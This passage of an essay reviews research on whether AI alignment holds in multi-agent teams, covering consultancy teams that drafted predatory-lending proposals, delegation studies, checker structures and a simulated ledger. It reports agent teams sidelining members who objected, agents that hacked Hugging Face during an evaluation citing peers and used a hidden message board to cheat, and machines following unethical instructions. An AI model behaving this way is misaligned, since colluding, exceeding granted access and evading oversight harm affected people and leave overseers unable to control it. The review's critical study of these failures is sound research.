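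Later work on other models also found mixed results. In *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026), letting one model delegate harmful requests to another made full compliance more common for four of six models, but less common for Kimi K2.5 and much less common for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Whether alignment composes

Shen and colleagues conclude from their results that "alignment does not compose by default". If this means that good behaviour by a single model does not guarantee good behaviour by a team, the Opus 4.1 results are enough to show it. If it means that teams normally behave worse than their members, the results for Opus 4.5 and the GPT models are evidence against it.

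It is also unclear whether the members were aligned to begin with. The researchers tested the model alone on the whole task, but did not test each member in its role. A model that refuses to plan predatory lending might still forecast the revenue from it when asked only for the forecast. If an aligned member would have to recognise the problem in that role too, these members were not aligned. Their failure is then little evidence about the theoretical dispute over Christiano's proposal, in which Yudkowsky could stipulate that the people were good. Either way, testing a model alone is not enough for a company to approve a team.

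Real incidents raise the same difficulty. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation discusses OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. One agent reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it". But OpenAI had disabled its monitoring for these evaluations and was using models that refused less. The agents that found the group's hidden message board were also probably already looking for ways to cheat.

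Anderson, citing Shen and colleagues, suggests that one could regard such a group as an agent that is less aligned than its members. The consultancy teams offer some support, because they worked around members who refused, as an agent that wanted to finish the proposal would. But each member may only have been writing to whoever was useful for its own task. Distinguishing these explanations would require changing what the team gains by excluding members and checking whether it stops excluding them.

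*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) draws a much broader conclusion from studies like these. The paper makes three claims. Human values are too varied and changeable to provide a single fixed target. Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee in general that a complex system will meet it in every situation. And even if every system met its target, the systems could still cause harm together, so alignment "has to be re-established at each level of organization".

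The experiment has little bearing on the first two claims. It avoided the problem of defining a target by using a document Anthropic had already published. The claim about guarantees rests mainly on proofs that checking a system is intractable or impossible in the worst case, and Großmann accepts that people can solve narrow alignment problems. Großmann also argues that rare failures add up. If one proposal in 10,000 is seriously harmful, a service that writes a million proposals will produce about 100 seriously harmful ones. The few very bad proposals by Opus 4.5 teams are a reason to take this argument seriously.

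The results support only part of the third claim. When Opus 4.5 replaced Opus 4.1 in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the teams' ethics scores nearly caught up with the single model's, even though nobody had redesigned the teams. So it is not always necessary to re-establish alignment at the team level. But the same upgrade left the gap in the news task unchanged, which supports testing again at each level. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies of group behaviour cited in the paper established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

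### Structure as a repair

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) is more optimistic about teams, arguing that human institutions have never relied on perfectly trustworthy members. Institutions divide duties and have people check one another's work, and AI teams could do the same.

Waites built a team of AI agents to write documents. A Composer writes a draft from source material. A Corroborator compares each claim with the sources and can send the draft back. If the draft passes, a Critic that cannot see the sources scores its argument out of 100, and the Composer revises it until the score reaches 85. The software withholds the sources from the Critic, so this separation does not depend on the Critic following instructions.

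The Corroborator judged that 381 of 733 drafts, or 52 per cent, contained at least one unsupported claim. In one case, Waites's system had to summarise a literature review, but the source was only a list of search results. The Corroborator rejected two drafts, the first for inventing themes. The Critic gave a third draft, which only listed what the source contained, a score of 28. The Composer then refused to invent a summary and suggested four alternatives, which scored 85.

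These observations do not show that the structure made the team reliable. Nobody independently checked the Corroborator's verdicts. The nearly even split between passes and failures, which Waites takes as a sign of real quality control, is also what a coin toss would produce. The average score rose by 24.9 points between first and final drafts, but some rise was expected because revision stops when the score is high enough. Waites did not compare the team with a single model that wrote, checked and revised its own work, and a person supervised throughout. The system also drafted the paper about itself. Waites acknowledges most of these limits and calls for controlled experiments.

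*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) reports such an experiment in a simulated mining settlement. A central ledger checks everything the inhabitants try to do against the true state of the world and rejects anything invalid. The researchers kept the ledger and damaged, misled or replaced the inhabitants' minds. When they planted a false belief, inhabitants who trusted the source wasted about 900 actions per run, but the ledger rejected all 5,455 resulting attempts. When a language model replaced the original minds, it claimed 2,581 times to have completed a task, and every claim was true. Those claims therefore didn't test whether the ledger catches false ones, so the rejected attempts are better evidence that it works.

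The ledger's guarantees did not depend on the quality of the members, as Waites had hoped to show. But they cover only facts the ledger can check, and no ledger records whether a loan is predatory. Marsden and colleagues also did not test a capable agent trying to get around the rules.

Checking seemed to help in Waites's team and fail in the Anthropic consultancy. The checkers' authority is a more likely reason than limits on what members can see alone, since both teams have such limits. The Corroborator in Waites's team has the sources it needs, and no draft can advance without its approval, while the consultancy's objectors could only send emails.

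Shen and colleagues did not test this, because their teams varied in which members communicated and in members' instructions, but not in which members could stop a proposal. Across a sample of 90 consultancy teams of 3 to 16 members, whether a team was hierarchical or flat made little difference, but telling more members to ignore ethics lowered the ethics scores. The paper's introduction mentions experiments showing that simple review does not close the gap, but the paper does not report them and leaves monitors to future work.

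*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) calls for experiments that would fill this gap, in which matched groups of agents work under different rules. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) adds that researchers should compare any gain from better rules with the gain from more capable members. For the consultancy, that could mean giving one Opus 4.1 team a member with a veto and comparing it with an ordinary Opus 4.1 team and an ordinary Opus 4.5 team.

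### Teams that include people

Neither the Anthropic teams nor the simulated settlement included people. Most experiments with people were designed to answer different questions, but some of their findings are relevant to how mixed teams might lose a constraint.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. People asked for more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine exactly what to do. Machines were also far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. The bank in the Anthropic study made a similarly vague request, asking for better "targeting" of profitable customers without mentioning exploiting anyone. A mixed team could therefore lose a constraint when a person prefers not to spell out what they want, and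 again when a manager divides the work.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work on advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The human-AI teams produced 50 per cent more advertisements per worker, with better text but worse images, and their advertisements were more alike. They also delegated more and kept their conversation closer to the task. These results match the consultancy's higher output and narrow focus, but Ju measured quality, clicks and costs, so the experiment cannot show whether the human-AI teams also paid less attention to ethics.

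Diffusion of responsibility may not transfer so easily to teams that include AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that people hold themselves more responsible for a bad result when their teammate is an AI than when it is a person. To test this, the researchers asked people to imagine assessing loan applications with an AI or a human teammate, then rate their own responsibility from 0 to 100. What people say about an imaginary case may differ from what they do under a deadline. They can also feel responsible for a decision without having the information or authority to change it.

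The exclusion of objectors is harder to predict. A person left out of the team's emails can phone the client, go to a manager or contact a regulator, none of which the consultancy's members could do. But Robodebt's officials had these options too, and many stayed silent.

Researchers could study this directly by replacing one member of the consultancy with a person. Part of the design could follow *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), in which 217 students discussed moral questions in 93 groups, some made up only of people and others with either a supportive or a sceptical AI teammate. If similar groups worked on the bank's request, and only some of the people could stop the proposal, the results would show whether a human member can protect borrowers by objecting or needs a veto to do so.
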